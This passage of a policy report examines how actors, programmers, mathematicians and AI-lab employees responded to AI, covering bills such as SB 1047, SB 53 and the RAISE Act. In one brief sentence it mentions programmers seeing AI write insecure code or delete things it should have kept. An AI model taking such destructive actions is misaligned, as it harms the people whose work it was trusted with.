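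SAG-AFTRA, voice actors and concept artists supported AB 412. According to SAG-AFTRA, the bill would have let copyright owners ask a developer whether it had trained on their work, and sue if the developer did not answer. The Assembly passed it in June 2025, but it stalled in a Senate committee in July. The WGA's list of its lobbying, updated in November 2026, still describes AB 412 as a bill, and the two-year legislative session is now over, so it has probably lapsed.

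The NO FAKES Act would let people sue those who make or distribute unauthorised replicas, with exceptions for uses such as news and parody. OpenAI and YouTube supported the 2025 version, as did the unions and record companies. It appealed to platforms partly because it would protect them from liability if they removed a replica promptly after a complaint. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigns for free expression online, objected that platforms would remove lawful satire too. The bill would also preempt many state laws on replicas. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current congressional term ends in January 2027.

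SAG-AFTRA has seldom asked legislators to stop productions from using AI. It did support a 2023 New York bill that would have denied film tax credits to productions whose use of AI displaced workers. The bill was closer to ordinary job protection, although such credits are meant to create jobs anyway.

British creators have so far blocked a copyright change they opposed, but they have not won the disclosure rule they wanted. In December 2024 the government proposed letting AI developers train on copyrighted works unless the owners opted out. More than 1,000 musicians, including Kate Bush, released an album of silence in protest. In the House of Lords, the film director Beeban Kidron led a campaign to amend an unrelated data bill so that developers would have to disclose their training material. The Lords voted for versions of the amendment several times in May and June 2025, and the Commons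 removed it each time.

The resulting act required the government only to publish an economic assessment and a report. When ministers reported in March 2026, they no longer had a preferred option and left copyright law as it was. A photographer cannot easily opt out once copies of her pictures are all over the internet, and creators also objected to having to ask companies not to use their property.

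### What creators' wins do for safety

Rules against impersonation probably do the most for people outside the entertainment industry. Voice cloning lets a swindler imitate a grandson in trouble or a company's finance director. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of his colleagues. Famous actors made legislators pay attention, but SB 683 protects anyone whose likeness is misused, and NO FAKES would do the same nationally. Fraud was already a crime, and few fraudsters will obey a court order, so the greater benefit may come from the pressure on platforms and voice-cloning companies, which courts can find.

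Disclosure of training data could help outside researchers find hazardous material in it and check whether the answers to a safety test had leaked into a model's training. AB 412 would have helped them little, because it would have let copyright owners ask only about their own works. A federal bill that the WGA endorsed in 2024 would have required developers to disclose all the copyrighted works they used. That would have been more useful, though it is hard to tell what a model can do from a list of titles.

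Consent and payment rules have much less to do with catastrophic risk, because paying novelists doesn't make a model less dangerous. SAG-AFTRA did support SB 1047, California's failed frontier safety bill of 2024, but that was separate from its campaigns on replicas and copyright. Some creators reply that they never promised to prevent catastrophes. Crabtree-Ireland defended the California laws by saying that nobody should become "someone else's unpaid digital puppet", which is a good reason for a creator-rights rule even though it isn't about safety.

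Expensive licences could also reduce the number of AI developers. Anthropic had announced $13 billion in new investment three days before its $1.5 billion settlement became public in September 2025. A start-up with $50 million could not have paid that much, and nor could a university that wanted to train an open model for safety research. Fewer developers might be easier to regulate, but they would also face less competition and have more political influence. Creators answer that developers pay for chips and electricity, and that nobody expects a power company to supply a start-up for free. Creators could meet much of the objection by supporting a collective licence that charges more as a developer's revenue rises and is free for non-commercial research. This would need legislation or wide agreement among rights holders, and neither exists yet.

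Much of the money may also go to companies. The studios own most film scripts, so the WGA had to urge them to defend the copyrights and then bargain for notice when they sell licences. News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI was worth more than $250 million over five years, according to *The Wall Street Journal*, which News Corp owns, and the public terms included nothing for individual reporters. Book authors have done better. When HarperCollins arranged to license some non-fiction for AI training in 2024, it asked each author's permission and offered $2,500 a book. The difference depends largely on who holds the rights, so a law that strengthens copyright will help many creators only if their contracts entitle them to a share.

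The lawsuits have had some drawbacks for the public. In May 2025, the judge handling evidence in the *New York Times* case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because they might show the model reproducing articles. The order lasted until September. Users had no say in the dispute, even if they had confided in the chatbot about an illness or a divorce. But the lawsuits have forced companies to reveal how they obtained their data, and *Bartz* made piracy expensive. A developer that expects to defend its choices in court has a reason to keep better records, which safety regulators could use too.

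### Why creative workers organised best

Hollywood's unions existed decades before ChatGPT. They had staff lawyers, strike funds and contracts that were due to expire, so they could raise AI in negotiations that were already coming up. Their members were also used to bargaining over technology. Actors have long received residuals, which are payments for reuse of their work, and the rules for digital replicas build on that idea.

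The film and television industry is also unusually concentrated. A handful of studios bargain through one alliance, so one contract covers most major American films and television series. Video game companies also bargain jointly. An illustrator, by contrast, may have 50 clients in a dozen countries, and even if all of them promised not to use AI, their new competitors could still use it.

Fame gives actors leverage that few other professions have. In May 2024, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT voice within days after Scarlett Johansson complained that it sounded like her, and she did not have to sue. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two much less famous voice actors, sued the company Lovo that month for allegedly cloning their voices, and waited until July 2025 for a ruling that part of their case could proceed.

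Creators can also describe their loss as a theft of property, which courts and legislators understand. A radiologist whose skills help to train a machine has a similar complaint, but the hospital usually controls the scans and nobody owns a way of reading them. The property claim helps people whose work or likeness a company has copied, but does little for a young actor whom no studio has filmed or a writer who has yet to sell a script.

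## Why have programmers organised so little, and what have they done instead?

Programmers felt the effects of AI as early as any profession. The first version of the Stanford payroll study found that by July 2025 employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. Yet programmers have no licence, few unions and no national association that campaigns to limit what AI may do in their field. About 10% of American employees belong to a union. The share is about a third in education and library jobs, but only around 3% or 4% in computer and mathematical occupations, according to recent figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

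Students have reacted more visibly than working programmers. In autumn 2026, enrolment in computer and information science fell by 12.4% at four-year colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% in graduate programmes, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026). Total enrolment hardly changed, and enrolment in health subjects grew by 6.2% at four-year colleges. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) linked the shift partly to uncertainty about AI. But technology firms had also been hiring less since the pandemic boom, and new limits on federal loans may have discouraged some graduate students.

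People who dislike what is happening to them can leave or complain, which the economist Albert Hirschman called "exit" and "voice". Those who can leave easily have less reason to complain. An 18-year-old who fears AI can study nursing instead of programming. If enough students do so, the remaining programmers will face fewer new competitors. Licensing has the same effect, but it requires a legislature to act.

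### No licence, partly by choice

Unlike lawyers and clinicians, programmers had no licensing law to extend to AI. They had a chance to become licensed but showed little interest. Texas began to license software engineers in 1998, and a national council of engineering boards offered an exam for them from 2013. Only 81 people had taken it when the council dropped it in 2019. The Association for Computing Machinery, a large society of computing professionals, had opposed licensing in 1999 because it doubted that a licence would make software safer.

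Programmers may lack both unions and a licence for the same reason. For decades, demand for them grew so fast that they hardly needed protection from competitors, and a licence would have been a nuisance to the many who were self-taught. The lack of a licence does not itself explain the lack of unions, since screenwriters are unionised without one.

### Mobility and company shares

During the boom, a programmer who wanted better pay could change jobs. Someone who expects to leave within two years gains little from a union contract that may take that long to negotiate. In *Tech Workers' Leverage Over Employers Is Shifting* (2026), an interview in the socialist magazine Jacobin, the organisers JS Tan and Clarissa Redwine discuss how technology workers lost the enormous leverage they had a few years ago, especially because of AI.

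If programmers stayed out of unions mainly because they could easily change jobs, unions should grow as changing jobs gets harder. There are some signs of this. *Tech Workers Have Long Resisted Unions*, from San Francisco's public broadcaster KQED, reported in October 2026 that AI and immigration enforcement were giving employees new reasons to join, though Silicon Valley's office workers still largely had no ties to organised labour. Growth may be slow because programmers had little to strike about when they were scarce, and strikes put less pressure on employers now that AI can do more of the work.

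Pay in company shares could also discourage opposition to AI, because it gives employees a stake in whatever raises profits. Suppose an engineer earns $180,000 a year and will receive another $300,000 in shares over the next three years if she stays. If investors welcome a plan to replace some of her colleagues and the share price rises by 10%, she gains $30,000. But if she is dismissed too, she will usually lose any shares she has not yet received as well as her salary. She therefore has reason to support automation in general and to avoid annoying the managers who decide whom it replaces.

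There is little direct evidence that shares have this effect. Many programmers work for banks, hospitals and insurers, where few receive much stock and most still do not belong to unions. Shares may help to explain why programmers at Meta have organised so little, but not why those at a regional bank have done the same.

### Enthusiasm for the tools, and fear of refusing them

Many programmers like using AI. In the 2025 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, and 64% of professionals did not consider AI a threat to their jobs, down from 68% a year earlier. In a 2025 experiment by the research organisation METR, the AI tools of the time slowed 16 experienced developers down by 19%, but the developers believed they had worked 20% faster, so their enthusiasm evidently did not depend on actually saving time. These results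 are old for this subject, and programmers may have become more worried as AI has taken over more of their work.

In early 2025 the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out that AI was already automating software development without much opposition. Leicht, in *AI Policy & Labor Politics*, replied that the tools were not yet good enough to displace many people, and expected resistance once they improved. The tools are now much better, and programmers are talking more about unions, but they have not held anything like the Hollywood strikes. Displacement alone does not seem to be enough to make programmers organise.

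Some programmers may adopt AI because refusing it looks riskier. If a manager with ten programmers plans to keep only the seven most productive, anyone who refuses to use AI will probably be among the three who lose their jobs. All ten might keep their jobs for longer if they refused together, but each would have to trust the other nine, and they have no union to enforce such an agreement.

Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, said in August 2025 that he had fired engineers who had no good reason for not trying the company's AI tools. His remark shows why individual programmers comply, but not that fear keeps them out of unions. In November 2025, more than 1,000 Amazon employees signed an open letter that criticised the company's rush into AI and asked for a say in how it used the technology. They signed anonymously, which hints that fear does deter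 some programmers from organising.

### Unions at game studios and technology companies

Whether programmers organise depends partly on their employers, as well as on their own circumstances and temperament. In June 2022 Microsoft, which needed regulators' approval to buy the game publisher Activision Blizzard, agreed with the Communications Workers of America (CWA) not to oppose unions there. More than 2,000 workers at Microsoft's game studios have since joined, including programmers and artists as well as the testers who organised first. Testers at Microsoft-owned ZeniMax approved a contract in 2025 that requires the company to notify the union if AI could affect their work, and to negotiate if asked.

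Game workers had more reasons to organise than other programmers because they tend to earn less, work long hours before a release, and have been through several rounds of layoffs. But the same employees had made much less progress before Microsoft promised not to resist, which suggests that employer resistance also matters. Union membership in the public sector supports this, since about a third of American public employees belong to unions, compared with about 6% of employees in private companies. In Jacobin's *Unions Can Save Tech Workers and Tech Work* (2026), two technology workers at the University of California describe how they unionised.

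At Google's parent company, by contrast, the Alphabet Workers Union has no general right to bargain for the workforce. It started in 2021 and had about 1,400 members two years later, fewer than 1% of the company's employees. Yet in 2018 thousands of Google staff protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military, which the company then let expire, and about 20,000 walked out over its handling of sexual misconduct. Jacobin's *Reckoning With the Failures of Tech Worker Organizing* (2026) examines why it was so hard to turn such victories into lasting power. Part of the reason may be that a union needs members who keep paying dues between disputes, which is harder to sustain than the agreement on a single grievance needed for a one-day walkout.

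Organised action over layoffs in 2026 has so far consisted largely of recruitment, and there is little sign yet that it has prevented any layoffs. After Meta cut about 8,000 jobs in May, the Alphabet union's board urged technology workers to organise, according to Wisconsin Bail Out the People Movement's *In Wake of Meta Layoffs, Alphabet Workers Union-CWA Calls on Tech Workers* (2026). In *As AI Threatens Tech Workers, Their Workplaces Become Sites of Class Struggle*, Smith (2026) argues that these workers need forms of organising that go beyond labour law and grievances within one workplace.

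Weak organisation harms the public too. The nurses' union could gather its members' complaints about hospital software and take them to legislators. Every day, programmers see AI write insecure code or delete something it should have kept, but no organisation collects what they know and uses it to press for rules.

### Campaigns against skilled-worker visas

Some American programmers have campaigned harder against competition from foreign workers than against AI. Their main target is the H-1B, a temporary visa for skilled workers. Nearly two-thirds of H-1Bs go to people in computer-related jobs. The Washington Alliance of Technology Workers, which Microsoft contractors founded in 1998, spent years in court trying to end a programme that lets foreign students work in the United States after graduating. The alliance lost in a federal appeals court in 2022.

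In December 2024 the H-1B visa divided Donald Trump's supporters. Populists and groups such as US Tech Workers wanted tighter limits, while technology executives argued that companies needed the talent. Leicht thought the executives had mostly won, and expected a similar dispute about AI. In September 2025, however, Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new H-1B applications.

The campaigners have a reasonable complaint about how the visa works. An H-1B worker who loses her job normally has 60 days to find another employer or leave the country, so she is in a poor position to demand higher pay or join a union drive, and this can weaken her American colleagues' bargaining position too. Letting her change employers more easily would fix this without excluding anyone. Excluding her does nothing to limit AI, and may encourage a company to automate the job or move it abroad. The campaigns have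 also set American and H-1B programmers against each other while AI threatens both.

### The lawsuit over GitHub Copilot

Programmers did go to court early. In November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT appeared, a group of them sued Microsoft, OpenAI and GitHub, the Microsoft subsidiary where millions of developers store and share code. The defendants had trained Copilot, an AI system that writes code, on GitHub's public projects. The programmers sued anonymously, as J. Doe. One of their lawyers, Matthew Butterick, is also a programmer and later represented the visual artists who sued the makers of image generators.

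The plaintiffs had published their code under open-source licences, which let anyone use it for free under certain conditions, commonly that every copy carry the author's name and copyright notice. They alleged that Copilot sometimes reproduced their code almost word for word without these notices. They sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which forbids removing such notices to conceal infringement and allows damages of $2,500 to $25,000 for each violation. They did not sue for copyright infringement itself, so the case did not depend on fair use.

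A federal appeals court rejected this claim on 16 September 2026. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026), Judge Eric Miller of the Ninth Circuit accepted that the programmers faced a substantial enough risk of injury to sue. But he ruled that Copilot had not removed anything, because it produced new code that had never contained the notices. By the same logic, writing out a poem from memory without the poet's name does not remove the name in the way that tearing the title page out of a book of poems would.

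The programmers also wanted to argue that the companies had removed notices earlier, while preparing the code for training. Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit* reported that the court refused to consider this because the programmers had not given enough warning that they wished to pursue it. Another plaintiff could still try that argument. The appeal covered only the 1998 Act, which leaves two claims for breach of contract, one over the open-source licences and one over GitHub's own terms and policies. Even if the programmers win on the licences, it may be hard to put a price on missing credit for code they gave away.

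Other programmers had reason to welcome the ruling. Mullin (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, called it a big win for internet users and programmers. Programmers constantly adapt one another's code, and under a broader reading of the Act some could have faced heavy damages for leaving out a notice. Novelists rarely need to copy each other's paragraphs, so strong rights for creators suit them better than they suit programmers.

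The programmers sued over credit for their code. If they had won everything they asked for under the Act, Copilot might have had to add the right names to the code it copied, but it could still have replaced them.

### Employees of AI laboratories

The programmers and researchers who build the most powerful models have instead organised around the dangers of those models. In September 2024 around 120 current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta publicly supported SB 1047, the California frontier safety bill that OpenAI opposed and Governor Newsom later vetoed. As Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* reported, they warned that the most powerful models might soon make it easier to obtain biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. They thought developers could feasibly test for such dangers and put reasonable safeguards in place.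 Their statement did not mention jobs. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google, and Jan Leike, who had led work at OpenAI on controlling future AI systems.

A hundred and twenty people are too few to matter as voters, but they may know things that legislators cannot find out any other way. An employee may have seen a model fail a safety test or a manager cut short an evaluation to meet a release date. Lawyers can show a judge a chatbot's bad advice because anyone can ask it a question, but nobody outside the company can see test results that it keeps secret.

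Employees who reveal such things take a considerable risk. American whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report that their employer has broken the law, and a developer that skips a test for biological risk breaks no law unless a statute requires the test. SB 1047 would have protected staff who reported dangerous models. The fear of losing company shares can also keep people quiet. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and threatened to cancel shares they had already earned if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, would not sign, although by his account the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the threat after journalists exposed it. In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former employees of leading laboratories published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which asked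 companies to let staff raise concerns about risk without retaliation.

Laboratory employees who support a strict safety law are more credible than most supporters of a rule because the law could reduce the value of their shares, whereas a bar association stands to gain from a practice restriction it supports. But laws that require safety tests also create work and status for the people who run the tests, and employees of a cautious company may like a law that makes its rivals behave the same way. The signatories were also a small minority of the four companies' staff, and many of the others may have disagreed with them.

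Later campaigns have addressed a wider range of issues. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal court to let them support Elon Musk's case against the company's plan to end its non-profit parent's control of its business. That spring, about 300 of Google DeepMind's London staff were trying to join a union, the Financial Times reported, mainly because they objected to the sale of AI to the military. In February 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic, their competitor, in its refusal to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. None of these campaigns was mainly about pay or displacement. People who build AI will apparently take risks to influence how it is used and controlled, though programmers as a whole do little to protect their own jobs.

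### What mathematicians have asked for

Like programmers, mathematicians don't need a licence to work, and by mid-2026 AI was solving problems they had failed to solve for decades. They responded faster than programmers, with public declarations instead of lawsuits.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) appeared on 2 June, endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, the field's main global body. It grew out of a conference of about 60 people in the Netherlands the previous September. *Mathematicians sign declaration to rein in AI use* (Sloman, 2026) describes some of the problems behind it. Journal editors were receiving more AI proofs than they could check, and AI models were repeating people's ideas without crediting them. Companies also kept their methods private. Google DeepMind, for example, took more than a year to publish a peer-reviewed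 account of how its AlphaProof system had solved competition problems.

Most of the recommendations in the *Leiden Declaration* concern credit and mathematicians' control of their own field. The declaration calls for researchers to disclose their use of AI, treat only humans as authors and take responsibility for every result. It also calls for public laboratories that do not depend on industry. Another recommendation is to require consent before anyone uses mathematical writing as training data, which would be a creator-rights rule. But the declaration then suggests that publishing contracts should let authors opt out, the approach that British creators opposed.

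The declaration recommends that governments regulate the AI industry, citing military use, mass surveillance, misinformation and environmental damage. These are public safety concerns in a broad sense, but the declaration does not propose tests for catastrophic risk. It also advises policymakers not to believe the industry's hype about what AI can do. That advice soon looked dated, at least for mathematics. Three months later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, wrote that AI could now solve major outstanding problems in many branches of the subject.

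The medallists' declaration, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, is mainly about the purpose of mathematical work. Tao (2026), one of the signatories, published it on his blog. In AI safety, "misalignment" usually means that a system pursues goals its makers did not intend, but the medallists apply the word to AI companies. The companies solve famous problems to show what their models can do, whereas mathematicians value those problems because working on them produces new ideas and trains students. The medallists also complain about hurried announcements that leave out earlier work, but they do not propose a specific rule. By 18 September the declaration had more than 7,000 signatures, according to *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026).

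Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, agreed that there was a crisis but did not sign the letter. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026), he objects to the claim that solving problems is only a means to understanding, since many mathematicians, including him, see understanding as a means to solving problems. But he supports part of the medallists' case with a story from his childhood. At about 11 he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began by subtracting each cube from the next. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61, those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, and those always differ by 6. He never proved the theorem, but he understood such sequences much better when he met them again at school, a benefit he would have missed if a machine had simply given him a proof.

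Gowers is also a displaced expert. His group in Cambridge has been trying to teach computers to prove theorems by studying how people do it, and he writes that AI has removed one of the main reasons for this work by proving theorems without the group's insights.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, replied to the medallists that ideas of understanding have always changed. He noted that some human proofs, such as the classification of finite simple groups, already run to thousands of pages that no one person can fully absorb. His employer has a stake in the dispute, but the example is sound. It does not quite answer the medallists, because the people who wrote those pages understood their own parts, while there may be no one who understands any part of a proof that AI produces.

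A follow-up, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), made more concrete demands on 29 September, after more than 600 mathematicians had answered a survey. It asks AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders cannot use. If they continue, it asks them to publish the prompts, the time taken, the estimated cost, and how many problems of similar difficulty the model failed to solve. It also asks them to pay for the work people must do to understand the results, through independent non-profits that already distribute grants.

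Mathematicians would receive much of that money, so their demand is partly self-interested. But it would not stop anyone from using AI to do mathematics, and the resulting explanations would be open to everyone. Publishing failures would also help safety somewhat, because it is hard for outsiders to judge how reliable a model is when the company reports only its successes.

Mathematicians had several advantages over programmers. Their field is small, a single international union could endorse a text, and their most famous members could quickly get newspaper coverage. Many of the signatories hold permanent university posts, so their employers were unlikely to dismiss them for signing. Those posts may also explain why the declarations focus much more on purpose than on redundancy, though the Leiden group did warn that students and early-career mathematicians would suffer most. But a declaration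 takes little effort to sign and binds nobody, and an AI company can ignore it more easily than a strike or a court order.

Some mathematicians would rather work with the companies. In October 2026, 32 of them met at Harvard and recommended lasting partnerships with industry and government. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) names AI safety as one of the aims. The mathematicians also want more formal proof, in which a computer checks every step. Engineers can use the same methods to prove that software meets its specification, which would contribute more directly to safety than a rule about authorship.

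## Have threatened professions strengthened laws on the most powerful AI models?

Most of the campaigns described so far were about the campaigners' own work, such as therapy or acting, but frontier safety laws don't protect any particular profession's work. Actors and other artists campaigned hard for one such bill, California's SB 1047, which failed. They had little to do with the weaker laws that later passed in California and New York. They may have helped those laws more by opposing a federal ban on state AI regulation, though they opposed it mainly for other reasons.

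| Measure | Outcome | Part played by threatened professions |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, 2024) | Vetoed | Helpful, not decisive |
| Ban on state AI laws (Congress, 2025) | Senate removed it | Helpful, perhaps decisive |
| SB 53 (California, 2025) | Enacted | Mostly absent |
| RAISE Act (New York, 2025) | Enacted in a weaker form | Mostly absent |
| Great American AI Act (Congress, 2026) | Not enacted | Obstructive, alongside safety groups |
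| AI regulator (Australia, 2026) | Announced | Helpful |

### SB 1047 and Hollywood

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have put heavier duties on developers than the later laws in California and New York. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) summarises these duties. Before training a model, a developer would have had to adopt a safety plan and make sure it could shut the model down. Before release, it would have had to assess the risks, put reasonable safeguards in place and submit to outside auditing. The bill would also have banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and created a state board to oversee developers.

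California's AI safety bill was the first AI bill SAG-AFTRA had backed that did not directly concern its industry. In a letter to Governor Newsom, which The Verge published in *Actors union and women's groups push Gavin Newsom* (2024), the union explained that the bill would make developers test for disasters such as cyberattacks on infrastructure. It also mentioned harms its members already knew, including deepfake pornography and stolen likenesses. The union was following 18 other AI bills that year, mostly about replicas, deepfakes and copyright, according to The Verge's *Hollywood is coming out in force for California's AI safety bill*.

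Actors' support for SB 1047 is the clearest case of a threatened profession supporting a frontier safety law that offered it no income. The bill would have let studios keep using AI in films as before, so it would have been a very indirect way to protect acting jobs, even if actors gain from anything that burdens AI companies.

On 24 September 2024, more than 125 actors, directors, musicians and other entertainment figures published an open letter urging Newsom to sign SB 1047. They thanked him for approving two laws on digital replicas the week before, and told him the bill was "about protecting everyone", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mark Hamill, Jane Fonda, J.J. Abrams urge Gov. Newsom* (2024). SAG-AFTRA's president and chief negotiator both signed. So did successful producers such as J.J. Abrams and Shonda Rhimes, who have less to fear from AI than background actors do and might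 save money by using it.

The supporters had different worries. The comedian Adam Conover dismissed much of the talk about a robot uprising as marketing, but thought the industry's billionaires were doing too little about real risks. Jason George, an actor who had helped negotiate the end of the 2023 strike, called performers "the canaries in the coal mine". His remark suggests how displacement can lead to a wider interest in safety. Actors had spent months bargaining over AI, so they took it seriously before most people did.

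Organisers solicited some of this support. Safe Secure AI's *Help spread the word!*, a campaign page for the bill, asked creators and influencers to record short videos, and the bill's sponsoring organisations offered them talking points and draft scripts. The open letter seems to have been more spontaneous, since a person in contact with the celebrities told The Verge that one of the signatories had written it. Recruited actors may be sincere, but the number of videos is weak evidence of how much actors cared about catastrophic risk before anybody asked them.

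In a letter of 19 September, the president of the voice actors' association and a fellow of the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked Newsom to sign both SB 1047 and AB 2013, which reflects voice actors' more familiar demand and makes developers publish summaries of their training data (NAVA Voices (2024)). Newsom signed only AB 2013. Unions whose members had less obvious reasons to fear AI also supported SB 1047. Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action's *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) lists the Iron Workers, a food workers' union, the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) and California's labour federation as supporters.

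### Why Newsom vetoed SB 1047

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also criticised it for ignoring whether a system was used in high-risk settings or for critical decisions, and for applying strict standards to even the basic functions of a large model. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of how AI was developing. He did not mention actors, but listed "disruptions in the workforce" among the current risks that other bills had addressed.

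Wiener replied that the governor was faulting the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Newsom had given a simpler reason at a technology conference that month, when he said that California dominated AI and that he wanted to keep it that way. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did investors, the former House speaker Nancy Pelosi and eight Democratic members of Congress from California. Fear of driving away the state's richest industry explains his veto at least as plausibly as the defects he listed.

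SAG-AFTRA and the artists who supported SB 1047 probably had no effect on its text, because they wrote to Newsom after the legislature had passed it in late August. The AI developer Anthropic had more influence, because legislators amended the bill in response to its complaints. Anthropic then decided that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

Newsom may also have found it easier to refuse the actors because he had just given them something else. On 17 September, SAG-AFTRA hosted him at its Los Angeles headquarters, where he signed the two replica laws. According to The Verge, some celebrities who supported SB 1047 suspected he did this to make it look as if he had signed every AI bill they cared about. There is no proof of that, and he could have judged each bill separately. But a union that wants one bill for its members and another for everybody risks having a governor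 sign the first, veto the second and still keep the union's goodwill.

The campaign may have done some good later. When Newsom vetoed the bill, he asked a group of experts to propose something better, and their report became the basis of SB 53. Hollywood's letters made it harder for him to do nothing, but so did the bill's support among scientists and about 120 laboratory employees, and a YouGov poll in which nearly 80% of voters nationally supported it, as Fortune (2024) reported. The actors helped, but nobody can say how much they contributed to SB 53.

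### The federal ban on state AI laws

Republicans in Congress put a ten-year ban on state AI regulation into a 2025 budget bill. The ban could have blocked or deterred frontier safety laws in every state, but unions and creative workers opposed it for other reasons. The AFL-CIO (2025), Actors' Equity, the American Federation of Musicians and other labour organisations warned senators in a letter about worker surveillance, automated firing, wage manipulation and deepfakes.

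Musicians also had a law to protect, Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which forbids unauthorised AI imitations of a person's voice. Nashville's music industry had campaigned for it. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, at first negotiated a compromise that would have shortened the proposed federal ban on state AI regulation to five years. She then abandoned the compromise, saying it could still let technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives", and proposed removing the ban altogether. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it on 1 July 2025.

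The ban was much closer to passing a day before that vote, when Blackburn still supported the compromise. Her change of mind may therefore have been decisive, and creators were one of the three groups she named. They were not the only influence on her. Many Republican governors, state attorneys general and child-safety groups also opposed the ban, and she had long campaigned for children's safety online. Still, this is probably the best example of a creator-rights rule helping frontier safety law, because musicians defending a law about voices helped keep California free to pass one about AI catastrophes.

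The industry tried again that autumn to preempt state AI laws, this time through a defence bill. AFL-CIO (2025) urged House members to keep preemption out of the bill. State legislators and attorneys general also objected, and Congress left it out in December. President Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws, but the order can't repeal them.

### SB 53 passed without the actors

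Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Unlike SB 1047, the law does not require developers to be able to shut a model down, and it does not ban the release of dangerous models.

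Threatened professions were almost entirely missing from the campaign for this law. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed 40 registered supporters, three of them variants of the name Encode, a youth-led AI policy group. The supporters were mostly AI safety groups, child-safety and consumer groups, and small technology companies. Only two were unions, SEIU's California branch and the Iron Workers. No organisation of performers, writers, lawyers or doctors was listed, though SEIU represents some nurses and other health workers, so one threatened profession was indirectly represented.

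A list from one committee hearing can miss later supporters, but the evidence from September is similar. On 24 September, 23 organisations wrote to Newsom in support of the bill (Encode (2025)). Most of them work on children's safety or the accountability of technology companies, and none is a union. They mainly argued that governments had failed to regulate social media in time and that young people had been harmed as a result. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office, quoted eight supporters, including researchers, entrepreneurs and the head of a foundation, but nobody from a union. Parents' groups now showed that people outside the field of AI also cared, as film stars had in 2024.

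The actors' union SAG-AFTRA was still active on AI that year, sponsoring AB 412, the bill on disclosing training data. California's labour federation was busy with a bill on automated dismissals. SB 53 also seemed to need their help less. Only two organisations, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, registered outright opposition, while four other business groups opposed the bill unless it was amended. Anthropic endorsed it before the final vote.

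SB 53 asked much less of developers than the failed bill that Hollywood supported, imposed no new liability for harm, and followed the recommendations of experts whom Newsom himself had appointed. Those differences are enough to explain why he signed it, so it would be a mistake to conclude from the two outcomes that Hollywood's support is harmful. SB 53 does show that a state can pass a modest transparency law without any help from threatened professions.

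The unions' absence may have mattered more for what the law contains. In July, Wiener agreed to amendments that would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but the final law does not require them. The July version also protected contractors who reported dangers, but the California Chamber of Commerce and its allies objected to treating contractors as employees. The final law protects only employees whose job involves assessing or managing critical safety risks. Unions know a great deal about retaliation against workers, so they could have argued about this clause with authority. They might still have lost, since business groups had more influence with Newsom on most of the AI bills that unions cared about.

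SB 53 gives unions a role in planning CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. The law sets up a 14-member consortium to plan the cluster, and the speaker of the Assembly appoints three members to represent "impacted workforce labor organizations". The consortium must also recommend ways to give priority to existing public employees when staffing the cluster. These provisions may have appealed to SEIU, which represents many public employees, although it had also supported SB 1047. They don't give unions a say in whether a developer's safety plan is good enough.

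### New York's RAISE Act

The New York legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Like SB 53, it required large developers to publish safety plans, but it was stricter in several ways. It gave developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and up to $30 million for later ones, and barred them from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. An early version also required independent audits.

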